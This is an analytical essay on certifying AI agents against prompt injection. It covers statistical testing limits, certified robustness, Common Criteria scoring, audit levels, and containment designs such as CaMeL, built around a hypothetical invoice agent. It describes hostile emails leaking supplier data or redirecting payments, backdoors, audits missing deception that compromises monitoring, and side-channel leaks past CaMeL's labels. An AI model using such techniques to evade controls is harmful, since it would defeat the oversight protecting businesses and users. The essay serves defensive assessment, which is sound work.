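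Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, think the conditions are so often unmet that most failure rates for software deserve no confidence. Their simplest example is a program that counts its own runs and breaks when the counter overflows. It works 65,535 times in a row and is then certain to fail. They also point to hidden functions that a malicious developer has set to run under chosen conditions. A backdoor in an AI model behaves the same way. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, had already replied to critics of this kind that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that probabilities let people argue about it openly. Both views allow the use of a bound for the conditions under which the testers obtained it, but a change of setting can invalidate it. Claude Opus 4.6's clean run in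 a coding environment gives a bound of 1.5%, far below the rates that VentureBeat reported for the same model in a graphical interface.

Testers can at least choose harder attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper on the public competition with 464 entrants, reports that attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. When the organisers tried successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten the most resistant models worked 44 to 81% of the time, while those that had beaten weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. If a strong model resists a thousand attacks collected from weak models, that is therefore poor evidence that it would resist harder ones.

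Faulty attack software can also make a system look secure. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, compared 102 implementations of attacks on image classifiers, scoring each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. One well-known attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts. An assessor using the second library could certify models that the first could break.

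One way to make the statistics valid would be to sample attackers instead of attacks. The assessor could hire separate teams, give each the same time and access, and count how many broke in. If ten teams all failed, the upper bound on the next team's chance of breaking in would be 26%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 teams, which few vendors would pay for. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers like those hired, not to a criminal with a better method or a newer AI model.

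### The limit on proving very low failure rates

Engineers ran into the limits of testing for accidental failures long before language models existed. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10^-9 per hour). Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is not excessive, since it leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the requirement takes about 3 billion failure-free hours of testing. That would take some 340,000 years on a single machine, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

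At NASA, Butler and Finelli examined two possible shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Using data from six programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that kept the software from meeting its reliability target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less.

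The second shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the others can outvote one that fails. If each version failed independently once in 10,000 hours, two would hardly ever fail together. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by the fact that some inputs are intrinsically difficult, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

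The same caution applies to layers of AI safeguards. Opus 5's safeguards include one layer that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions. The miss rates of two layers can be multiplied only if their misses are independent, and an adaptive attacker looks for attacks that both layers miss. If each layer missed 1% of attacks, more than one attack in 10,000 may therefore get past both. An assessor needs to test the layers together, against people who know that both are there.

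Running enough trials is easier for the invoice agent than for an aircraft, because a test email costs very little. If a million attack emails all failed, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.0003%. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheaper computing had already made very large simulated tests feasible for other software, and that the main doubts then shifted to whether the test equipment and the check on each result could be trusted. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since that depends on the system, the claim and the confidence required. For the invoice agent, a tester would have to notice every leak, including any the agent disguised as a routine reply, because a missed leak would be counted as a failed attack.

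### Certifying a failure rate with RoMA and gRoMA

Aviation has a numerical target for acceptable risk. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) criticise AI regulation for lacking one, since the EU AI Act and similar frameworks require acceptable risk without quantifying it. They propose a certificate with two stages. In the first, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variation that the certificate will cover, ε. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which requires a judgement about how much harm society will tolerate, not an engineering calculation.

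The second stage measures the system without access to its internals. The basic tool is RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), designed for models that sort inputs into categories. It works as follows:

1. Take an input that the model classifies correctly and make many copies of it, each with a random change no larger than ε.
2. Run every copy through the model and record its confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer.
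3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, using a standard statistical test. If they do not, rescale them mathematically and check again.
4. Use the curve to calculate the chance that a random change would push the wrong answer's score past a chosen threshold.

A second tool, gRoMA, extends this from one input to a whole category, such as images containing a pedestrian. It applies RoMA to a random sample of inputs from the category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the resulting upper bound is at most δ.

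The bell curve lets RoMA estimate failures too rare to observe. Suppose the wrong answer's score averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an error requires a score of 0.50. That is six standard deviations above the average, which happens about once in a billion times on a normal curve. A thousand samples without an error could produce this estimate, whereas counting errors would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the error rate. The extra precision comes entirely from the assumption that scores still follow the curve far beyond the observed range. Daniels and Tudor warn about assumptions like this, citing financial models that used the normal distribution and underestimated the chance of a crash.

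RoMA's estimates have been accurate where researchers could check them. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, its estimates differed from the true probabilities by less than 1%. It took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. On text with random typing errors, RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That is accurate enough for failure rates of several per cent, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion. The text check is therefore no evidence that RoMA can measure rates that low.

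Levy and Perl nonetheless aim for a failure rate of one in a billion in their main example, an automatic emergency brake. They present it as a proof of concept and describe the procedure without reporting a measured failure rate. The margin that gRoMA adds would be a serious obstacle in practice, because shrinking it to one in a billion with 99% confidence under Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 billion billion sampled images, even if none of them revealed a problem. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and that using it could deny certificates to systems that are safe enough.

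The method also has trouble with language models, because scores for text with random typing errors often fail the normality test, even after rescaling. The formal guarantee then no longer holds. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing or redefining the range of inputs until the scores pass, and flagging whatever remains uncertified. They acknowledge that random sampling can miss a small region of catastrophic inputs, so the method can certify an unsafe system.

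An attacker would search for exactly that region. RoMA treats failures as natural, random events, as aviation does, and Levy and Perl state that it does not cover malicious exploits or coordinated attacks. For the invoice company, it might help to estimate how often a smudged scan leads a model to misclassify an invoice, but it could not quantify the risk of the supplier data leak.

The first stage of the proposal is more useful for security than the second. A certifier who had to publish δ and ε before testing could not choose a threshold afterwards to suit the results, and anyone could repeat the test to confirm or refute them. The certifier would also have to retest after every material update. These requirements could apply to a test with hostile emails, provided the certificate described the attackers as carefully as Levy and Perl describe the inputs.

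### Mathematically certified robustness

Certified robustness avoids the need to sample attacks. It is a mathematical guarantee that a model's output will not change for any input within a stated distance of a given one. The guarantee covers every change within that distance, including attacks nobody has thought of, so an attacker who stays within the distance gains nothing by adapting.

Researchers have several ways to produce such guarantees. Interval bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that any permitted change could produce inside the model, and checks that no combination alters the answer. It is exact but requires special training and a lot of memory, so it does not scale well to large models. Randomised smoothing works with almost any model. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, lets the model classify each one, and takes the most common answer.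 If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, a small change to the input cannot overturn it. The guaranteed distance is

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b))

where σ is the amount of noise, a is a cautious (low) estimate of the winning answer's share, b is a cautious (high) estimate of the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The estimates come from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. With σ at 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, r is about 0.64.

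Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these guarantees do not yet amount to security. Their main objection is that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different answer but does not establish that the current answer is right. If an attacker has already altered an input and the model misclassifies it, the wrong answer can still be certified. A model that approved every invoice would be perfectly robust by this measure, since no change to an invoice would alter its decision. Researchers can overlook this problem in academic tests because, unlike a company using the model, they know the correct answers in advance.

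Another objection is to how the guarantee measures distance. The r of 0.64 is an ordinary straight-line distance, calculated from the changes to all the numbers that make up an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 such numbers, each between 0 and 1. If an attacker changes all of them equally, the guarantee covers a change of only 0.0017 to each, less than half a step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Nobody would notice a change several times larger. An attacker can also rotate the image slightly, which looks harmless but changes it a lot by this measure. The guarantees don't cover backdoors or model theft.

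Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can do harm. An attacker who can see them learns where not to look for a successful attack, so a company should restrict access to them. A company that believes it has a guarantee may also neglect its other defences, a risk they call "security theater".

They consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, and that the method's current users are specialists who understand its limits. They grant that a certificate can improve security, but expect the word "guarantee" to mislead the managers who eventually rely on it. This is a prediction about how people will behave, and they offer no study of companies that have used certificates. The mathematical objections are firmer, but if something outside the model did confine an attacker to small changes, the guarantee would mean that the attacker could not alter the output.

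To close the gap, Cullen and colleagues want researchers to develop guarantees that cover larger changes, more kinds of attack and more types of model. They also call for tests on realistic data, fair comparisons of computing costs, and software that outsiders can audit. They want research on how an organisation should combine a certificate with its other evidence about risk, as the invoice company would have to do.

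Researchers have begun to produce guarantees for text based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Such a guarantee could help when an attacker can make only small changes to a document someone else wrote. It offers the invoice agent much less protection, because the attacker writes the whole email and has no reason to keep it close to a genuine one.

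## Levels of assurance: attacker effort, depth of access and expiry

Nobody can sample the attackers who will email the invoice agent. Certifiers of smartcards and network equipment have long had a similar problem. They estimate how much effort the easiest successful attack would take, then certify that the product resists anyone who would put in less.

### Scoring an attack under the Common Criteria

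The Common Criteria is an international framework that governments use to certify the security of IT products. Its evaluation manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), measures the effort an attack requires, called its attack potential, by adding up points for five factors. (A newer edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in May 2026. The points below are those of 2022.)

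| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find, develop and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for information shared under a confidentiality agreement, 7 for information limited to certain teams, 11 for secrets known to a few people |
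| Access to the product | 0 if unlimited, 1 for less than a day, 4 for less than a month, 10 for a month or more |
| Equipment | 0 for readily available tools, 4 for specialised ones, 7 for custom-made ones, 9 for several kinds of custom-made ones |

A total of 0 to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. A single successful attack at or below the certified level fails the product. If an attack worth 21 points works, the product fails at High but may still pass at Moderate. Attackers can often trade one factor for another, such as by buying equipment to save time, so evaluators score the combination with the lowest total.

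The manual's example is a terminal protected by a pass number of four to six digits. Users may not repeat a digit or choose a run such as 3456. In the worst case a user picks only four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 without the 14 runs. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but the count resets every five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without locking it. Finding the number takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. A layman with ordinary equipment and no inside knowledge could do it within a week. The manual gives this attack 1 point, and the product fails at every level.

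Suppose evaluators find an email that gets the invoice agent to disclose its suppliers' data. An expert (6 points) needed two months to write it (7), using a specially trained attack model (4) and a copy of the agent's instructions, which the vendor gives only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement (3). Sending it requires brief access (1). The total is 21, so a certifier could state that the agent resists attackers of Moderate potential, provided the evaluators found no successful attack with a lower total.

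The proviso matters because an attack that nobody finds gets no score. A Moderate rating is still an inference from failed attempts, but it does not depend on future attacks resembling a random sample of past ones. The company can also compare the rating with the attackers it faces, for example by asking whether a criminal who wanted bank details would spend two months of an expert's time on them.

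Attacks that score above the certified level remain possible, and evaluators record the weaknesses they would exploit as residual vulnerabilities. That list is close to what a certificate of limits would need, but it can be short. FMV, the agency that runs Sweden's certification body, requires evaluators to report only the residual vulnerabilities one category above the certified level, because evaluators will not usually recognise those that are harder to exploit.

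### What the factors mean for a language model

The time factor combines the time needed to find an attack with the time needed to use it. Smartcard evaluators score the two separately, as O'Donoghue (2026) explains in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, prepared for an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and devices. Scoring them separately would be useful for language models, since an email that took two months to write takes seconds to copy. Once somebody publishes the wording, a layman can use it the same day with no inside knowledge, and the score for the attack on the invoice agent drops from 21 to 1.

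A published attack can also be used against other customers. O'Donoghue points out that stealing one connected device's key is often tolerable because each device has its own, but an attack that scales to many devices is catastrophic. Companies that buy the same agent share the same model, so a malicious email that works against one company's copy may well work against the others.

Lack of expertise may be becoming less of an obstacle to attackers. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) raises the argument that language models now give anyone enough knowledge to carry out some attacks, so evaluators should pay more attention to the resources an attack requires. The paper does not measure this effect, and Johann Rehberger's success against Claude Code suggests that skill still matters.

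Knowing a product's design can also help an attacker. Nasr and colleagues broke the defence MELON more often once they knew its design. An attacker can download an open model or rent a closed one, so what remains secret is mostly the agent's instructions, tools and filters.

Access is usually easy, because the invoice agent reads email from strangers. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a study of attacks on AI assistants, adds a factor for how much the user has to do. Its scale runs the other way, with more points for easier attacks. An attack that needs no action by the user gets 3 points, and one that depends on a common request, such as asking the assistant to show recent emails, gets 2. The invoice agent opens email without being asked, so attacks on it would get 3.

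A buyer can also make access harder. Under the Common Criteria, an attack does not count as exploitable if the opportunity ends before the attack can finish, for example when a key changes every week and the attack takes two weeks. The invoice company could limit how many emails from unknown senders the agent reads each day. This would slow an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts on the agent itself, but not one who has practised on a rented copy of the model and needs to send only one email.

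The equipment an attacker needs is mainly computing power. The manual classes hundreds of linked PCs as specialised, worth 4 points, and anything an attacker can download as standard, worth none. An automated attack program can therefore go from specialised to standard on the day its author releases it.

In 2026, certifiers were still working out how to score attacks on AI or by AI. O'Donoghue lists agentic AI as a "new topic" under the time factor but assigns it no points. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026), from the committee responsible for the standards behind the Common Criteria, describes a planned attack-potential table for deep learning. In March the table was a working draft, intended mainly for image recognition. The committee was also studying whether AI fits the existing idea of a product under evaluation, which assumes that the product is installed on the customer's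 premises. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has worked with testing laboratories since 2025 on methods for evaluating products that contain AI models. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026), a summary of an October conference talk, describes the resulting approaches as generic, with no specific evaluation levels.

### The objection that effort ratings are expert judgement

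Critics can fairly object that the points look more scientific than they are. The Common Criteria manual states that they are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Its own example is also open to dispute. The manual describes access to the terminal as "easy", which should add 1 point and make the total 2. But "easy" means less than a day and the attack takes 42 hours, so a strict evaluator might add 4 points instead, for a total of 5.

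The terminal fails either way, but such differences decide the result when a score is near a boundary. If a second evaluator judged that a proficient person could have written the email to the invoice agent, the agent's score would fall from 21 to 18, and it would lose its Moderate rating.

Ratings are even more open to disagreement when an attack combines several weaknesses. O'Donoghue describes an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor that exploited four vulnerabilities in turn. Each was worth 6 to 8 points for the work of finding it, which would count for little alone on the smartcard scale, where ratings start at 16. Together they come to 24 to 32 points, which could mean anything from Enhanced-Basic to High. The smartcard method gives little guidance on such combinations.

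Still, without these documented judgements, certifiers would often rely on undocumented ones. Evaluators must explain each estimate and describe their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, so a vendor or rival laboratory can challenge a particular number. The scores are probably better for ranking attacks than for measuring them. Certifiers of AI systems could reduce the guesswork by reporting their testers' actual effort, in hours, attempts and computing costs, separately from their estimate of what an attacker would need.

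### Fixed-time evaluation

Some schemes already set the testers' effort in advance. In a fixed-time evaluation, the evaluator finds as many weaknesses as possible within a set amount of working time. France's CSPN ("first-level security certification") and Germany's BSZ ("accelerated security certification") both work this way, and the European standard EN 17640 provides a common method. According to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), the method includes conformance tests, a review of known vulnerabilities, penetration testing and, where needed, a cryptography assessment. It also defines the skills evaluators must have and estimates the work for each task.

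If such a scheme allowed 20 working days for the invoice agent, a clean result would mean that a qualified evaluator had attacked one version of it for about a month without success. On the Common Criteria scale, an expert who works for a month with public information, brief access and standard tools has an attack potential of 11. A clean result would therefore be reasonable evidence that this version resists attackers up to roughly the Enhanced-Basic level, but weak evidence that it resists anyone with more time.

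Fixing the evaluation time makes the cost predictable, which suits products that change often, but a working day is no longer a consistent measure of effort. An evaluator with an automated attack program can send the agent thousands of hostile emails overnight, while an evaluator writing them by hand may manage a few dozen. A fixed-time certificate for an AI system would have to list the tools and computing budget as well as the number of days.

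### Grading attackers by what they know

WDTA's *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024), a standard from the World Digital Technology Academy whose lead authors work at the Chinese company Ant Group, grades attacks mainly by the information available to the attacker:

- Random attacks (L1) are ordinary questions, which software rewords in many ways.
- Blind-box attacks (L2) use general tricks, such as role play, without any knowledge of the model under test.
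- Black-box attacks (L3) use the model's replies to improve the next attempt, or reuse attacks that worked on open models.
- White-box attacks (L4) use the model's parameters to calculate which changes to the text make a harmful answer more likely.

The tester measures the attack success rate at each grade, multiplies it by a weight, and subtracts the sum of the results from 100% to get the score. WDTA suggests weights of 40%, 40%, 20% and 0% for a closed model, and 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% for an open one. Scores of 60 to 80 count as Qualified, 80 to 90 as Good, and 90 to 100 as Outstanding.

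With these weights, a closed model that resisted every random and blind-box attack but failed against every black-box attack would score 80, on the border between Qualified and Good. An open model that failed against every white-box attack but resisted all others would score 90, on the border of Outstanding. WDTA bases the weights on how likely each kind of attack is, which makes sense for estimating everyday misuse. But an adaptive attacker uses whichever method works, so the Common Criteria rule, under which one successful low-effort attack is enough to fail, suits the invoice agent better.

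The test also uses more prompts for the easier attacks. It needs at least 1,000 prompts, with 450 each for random and blind-box attacks but only 100 for black-box ones. If all 100 black-box attacks failed, the 95% upper bound on their success rate would still be 3%, even generously assuming the attacks were independent. WDTA wants the error in a measured rate to stay within 20% of that rate, which is 0.2 percentage points for a rate of 1%. By its own figures, 1,000 prompts can measure that rate only to within 0.53 percentage points.

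The grades are useful if the tester reports them separately. The invoice company would look first at the black-box rate, since a criminal can rent the model behind the agent. It would still need a separate test for harmful actions, because WDTA's test counts only the risky text a model writes.

### How deeply an assessor has looked

An attack rating depends on what the assessor was allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The levels grade confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whatever it is, so a high-level audit could firmly establish that a company's security is poor.

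| Level | Access | Reliance on the company's statements | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of querying several versions of a model, with filters on and off, plus some internal documents | Heavy | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to the systems' internals, with logs, incident records and staff interviews | Auditors mostly gather direct evidence, but assume that their samples are representative and nobody is deceiving them | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud |
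| AAL-3, high | Several years of full access to all models, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Auditors verify all important claims, but assume that the monitoring works | Deception that compromises the monitoring, and tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Almost none | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

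At AAL-1, an auditor can rule out glaring failures, such as a safeguard that does not work at all. At AAL-2, the auditor can also expose carelessness and cherry-picked test results, and checks that the examined model is the one customers use, which an attack rating alone does not establish. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, and an AAL-4 audit is meant to detect deliberate deception even by a well-resourced company.

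By January 2026, auditors had carried out early pilots of AAL-1, and Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of that year. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought these levels might be possible by early and late 2027 respectively if substantial investment began soon. They roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. Some co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and so have an interest in demand for audits, although the paper includes a frank account of what each level would miss.

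With deeper access, an AAL-3 auditor still could not promise to find every backdoor in a large language model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors go undetected even under full inspection, but their proof does not extend to large language models.

The levels also apply to whole companies, because an audit of a company's safest product can miss a riskier one. The invoice company would therefore learn about the developer of the model behind its agent, but perhaps nothing about the vendor that gave the agent access to supplier data.

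### Why results expire

A buyer who checks only a model's version number can miss changes that matter. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to a model's surrounding instructions, filters, tools, data sources or memory that make an earlier audit outdated or incomplete. If the vendor gives the invoice agent a new tool for looking up contracts, a hostile email can get the agent to open documents it couldn't access during the test, even though the model is the same.

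Under one proposal, auditors would attach validity conditions to their conclusions. A validity condition is a stated fact that must remain true for the certificate to stay valid, such as the model version, the safety settings or the way customers reach the system. The certificate would also define which changes are big enough to require a review. After such a change, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until the review was complete.

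Certificates for conventional products usually run for a fixed period. The records in sec-certs' *Common Criteria* include two certificates issued on 1 June 2026. One was issued under the European scheme for identity-document software and has an archive date in June 2031. The other was issued in the United States for network software and has an archive date in June 2028. Both periods are far longer than the few months between Anthropic's recent models.

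Certifiers do account for change in other ways. EU rules distinguish major from minor changes to a certified product (amendment on EUR-Lex). The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security advises evaluators, in *Scheme Note 22* (2022), to search the public vulnerability databases again if 30 days or more pass before they complete their final report.

For AI, it is hard to decide which changes count. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this and that behaviour can shift subtly or gradually. They suggest basing the timing of each check on how quickly the thing it covers changes, with yearly or half-yearly reviews of a company's governance, a new review after each release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of settings and behaviour.

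*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) goes further by proposing to replace periodic audits with continuous monitoring. Its software would turn evidence from many monitoring tools into pass or fail results and combine these into a status for each system and organisation. The paper demonstrates the approach by mapping Australian government guidance to Microsoft 365 Copilot. For the invoice agent, such monitoring could confirm within minutes that the email filter is on and the payment caps are unchanged, but it could not confirm that the filter would stop a newly invented attack.

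### When AI makes attacks cheaper

A rating can also expire while the product stays exactly the same. Suppose that, six months after certification, somebody releases a free program that automates the search for hostile emails. The attack on the invoice agent then needs much less effort:

| Factor | At certification | After the program's release |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months: 7 | One week: 1 |
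| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Confidential instructions: 3 | The same: 3 |
| Access | Brief: 1 | The same: 1 |
| Equipment | Specially trained model: 4 | Free download: 0 |
| Total | 21, High | 8, Basic |

The agent qualified for a Moderate rating in the first case but would fail at every level in the second. The numbers are invented, but certifiers report that attackers already save time this way. ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products*, a summary of a talk by two officials of Italy's cybersecurity agency, warns that attackers use AI to compare a program before and after a security patch. This can reveal new vulnerabilities within minutes, which makes patching less effective.

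Some attacks would not change a product's rating, however little effort they took. Common Criteria evaluators check that a product implements its cryptographic algorithms correctly, but their manual excludes attacks that exploit a weakness in an algorithm itself.

Suppose researchers used AI to find such a weakness and kept it secret while vendors switched to other algorithms. A product that depended on the weak algorithm could keep the highest rating. Making certificates valid only while no one has published a weakness in the algorithm would not help, because this one would still be secret. A certifier could instead agree to suspend certificates when a national cybersecurity agency privately warns it, though the suspensions might reveal which algorithm was weak.

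## Certifying the system around the model

A certifier can assume that an attacker already controls the model, as the NCSC advises designers to do, and certify how much harm the attacker could then cause. Such a certificate covers containment, so the certifier does not have to predict how well the model will resist the next attack. Its conclusions stay the same when somebody finds a new way to fool the model.

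### Starting from a compromised model

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, separates a technical failure from the harm that may follow. The expected loss from one kind of failure is

E[L] = P(F) × P(H|F) × E[S|H,F]

For an attack on the invoice agent, F is the event that the agent obeys a hostile email, H is the event that harm gets past the company's other controls, and S is the size of the loss. Attack tests estimate P(F), but only for attackers like the testers. A certifier who assumes compromise sets P(F) to 1 and examines H and S. If something outside the model caps S at £40,000, the expected loss from the attack cannot exceed £40,000, whatever the two probabilities are.

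The system around the model consists mostly of ordinary software, which evaluators know how to examine. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) relates such defenses to the reference monitor, an idea from a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor compares requests with a policy before allowing them. It must check every request, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. Payment software can meet all three requirements, but a large language model is far too big to meet the last.

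### Which controls an evaluator can check

Four kinds of control do most of the containing, and an ordinary security evaluation can settle more about some than others.

| Control | Example for the invoice agent | What an evaluator can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | The payment software enforces the caps | Whether it rejects excessive payments, and whether another route avoids it | Little, while the software and settings stay the same |
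| Isolation | The agent runs on a machine that can reach only the mailbox and finance software | Network rules, logins and known ways of breaking out | Flaws that nobody has found |
| Information-flow control | Software labels bank details and blocks them from outgoing email | Whether the software keeps the labels and enforces the rules | Wrong labels, and leaks through indirect signals |
| Human approval | A clerk confirms any change to a supplier's bank account | Whether the change can go ahead without the clerk | Whether a busy clerk would notice a false request |

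To check the permission limits, an evaluator could log in with the agent's credentials and submit one invoice for £5,001, then five for £5,000 on the same day. The payment software should reject the £5,001 invoice and the fifth £5,000 invoice. This test does not involve a language model, so the evaluator does not need thousands of trials to account for a model's unpredictability.

Human approval is much harder to assess. Narisetty and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people who receive constant requests stop reading them carefully. An attacker can also write a request that deceives both the clerk and the model. Srivastava would give human approval no credit until someone has measured how well it works by inserting errors into a realistic workload.

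Srivastava also grades the evidence for each control. The lowest grade requires only that the control exists. The higher grades require, in order, a design review, a measurement of the control's effect, and independent verification of that measurement. Nobody has tested whether this method improves decisions, but a certificate could include the grades to show that there is better evidence for a payment cap than for a clerk's attention.

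### How a cap limits payment losses to £40,000

The invoice company's worst case of £40,000, or two daily allowances of £20,000, does not depend on the model, so it applies equally to a hijacked model and to one with a backdoor. It does depend on how the company has set up its payments and its accounts, and a certifier would have to confirm several conditions:

- The daily allowance resets at close of business, when staff reconcile. Otherwise the attacker may get three allowances between reconciliations, worth £60,000. A cap on any 24-hour period avoids this problem.
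- Staff reconcile at weekends and on holidays, or the payment software stops the agent when a reconciliation is overdue. One missed reconciliation would raise the worst case to £80,000.
- The cap covers every copy of the agent together. Two agents with separate caps could also lose £80,000.
- The agent's login cannot raise the cap or make payments by another route.
- The agent cannot edit the records of orders and deliveries. Otherwise the attacker could invent an order and a delivery to match each false invoice, and the reconciliation would find nothing wrong.
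- Staff can stop the agent as soon as they find a false invoice.

An ordinary evaluator can check most of these in a few days. The hardest to check is whether staff will recognise a false invoice, which needs the same kind of test as human approval does.

A payment cap does not limit a leak of supplier data. A similar calculation for leaks would need a limit on how much the agent can disclose each day and a date by which somebody would notice. If the company has 400 suppliers and lets the agent look up 30 supplier records a day, an attacker could collect all 400 in two weeks, and reconciling payments would not reveal the leak.

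The simplest solution is to give the agent no access to bank details. The agent could pass a supplier's reference number to the payment software, which would look up the account. But the agent still needs the agreed prices to check an invoice, and those are confidential too. The company needs a way to control where such data goes after the agent uses it.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

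*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, an architecture for this purpose. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) describes CaMeL as a refinement of the programmer Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, which divides the work between two language models. A privileged model plans the task without ever reading untrusted data, and a quarantined model that cannot use any tools reads that data instead.

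CaMeL adds a program and a system of labels. In the invoice company, it could work like this:

1. The privileged model receives the company's instructions, but no supplier emails. It writes a short program that will read the invoice, find the matching order, look up the supplier's bank account in the finance software and approve the payment if the amounts agree.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program needs the invoice amount, the interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which returns a number.
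3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The amount came from a supplier's email, for example, while the agreed price came from the finance software and only staff and that supplier may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's policy. The policy might allow payments only to accounts listed in the finance software and forbid emails that contain another supplier's prices.

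The privileged model writes the program before either model sees the email, so a hostile email cannot add a step to it. An attacker who controls the quarantined model can only make it return false values for the program to use. For example, the email might cause it to return a new bank account for the supplier, but the payment would still go to the account in the finance software.

A dishonest supplier could still overstate an amount, and CaMeL would not detect the lie unless the order records contradicted it, so the company would still need its payment caps. CaMeL also does not try to prevent harm done through text alone, such as a misleading summary that a clerk believes.

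Results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office-style tasks and 629 attack cases, give some idea of CaMeL's drawbacks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, none of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 77% of the tasks under attack when it used OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an agent without it, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise have done. It also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, which would nearly triple what the invoice company pays for the model.

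AgentDojo uses fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks. As of June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues knew of no independent, standardised test of CaMeL and similar systems against adaptive attackers. They work for a company that builds this kind of defence, so their warning goes against their commercial interest. They expect such systems to be harder to beat, because an attacker who has fooled the model must still reach the goal through actions the policy allows.

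CaMeL's inventors found some ways around its labels. Their attacks use side channels, which reveal a secret through a system's visible behaviour. In one, the attacker makes the program fail only if the secret has a certain value, then watches whether a later, visible step takes place. Each attempt reveals whether the secret has that value, which is one bit of information. Garby points out that most information-flow control systems tolerate a leak of at least one bit per run.

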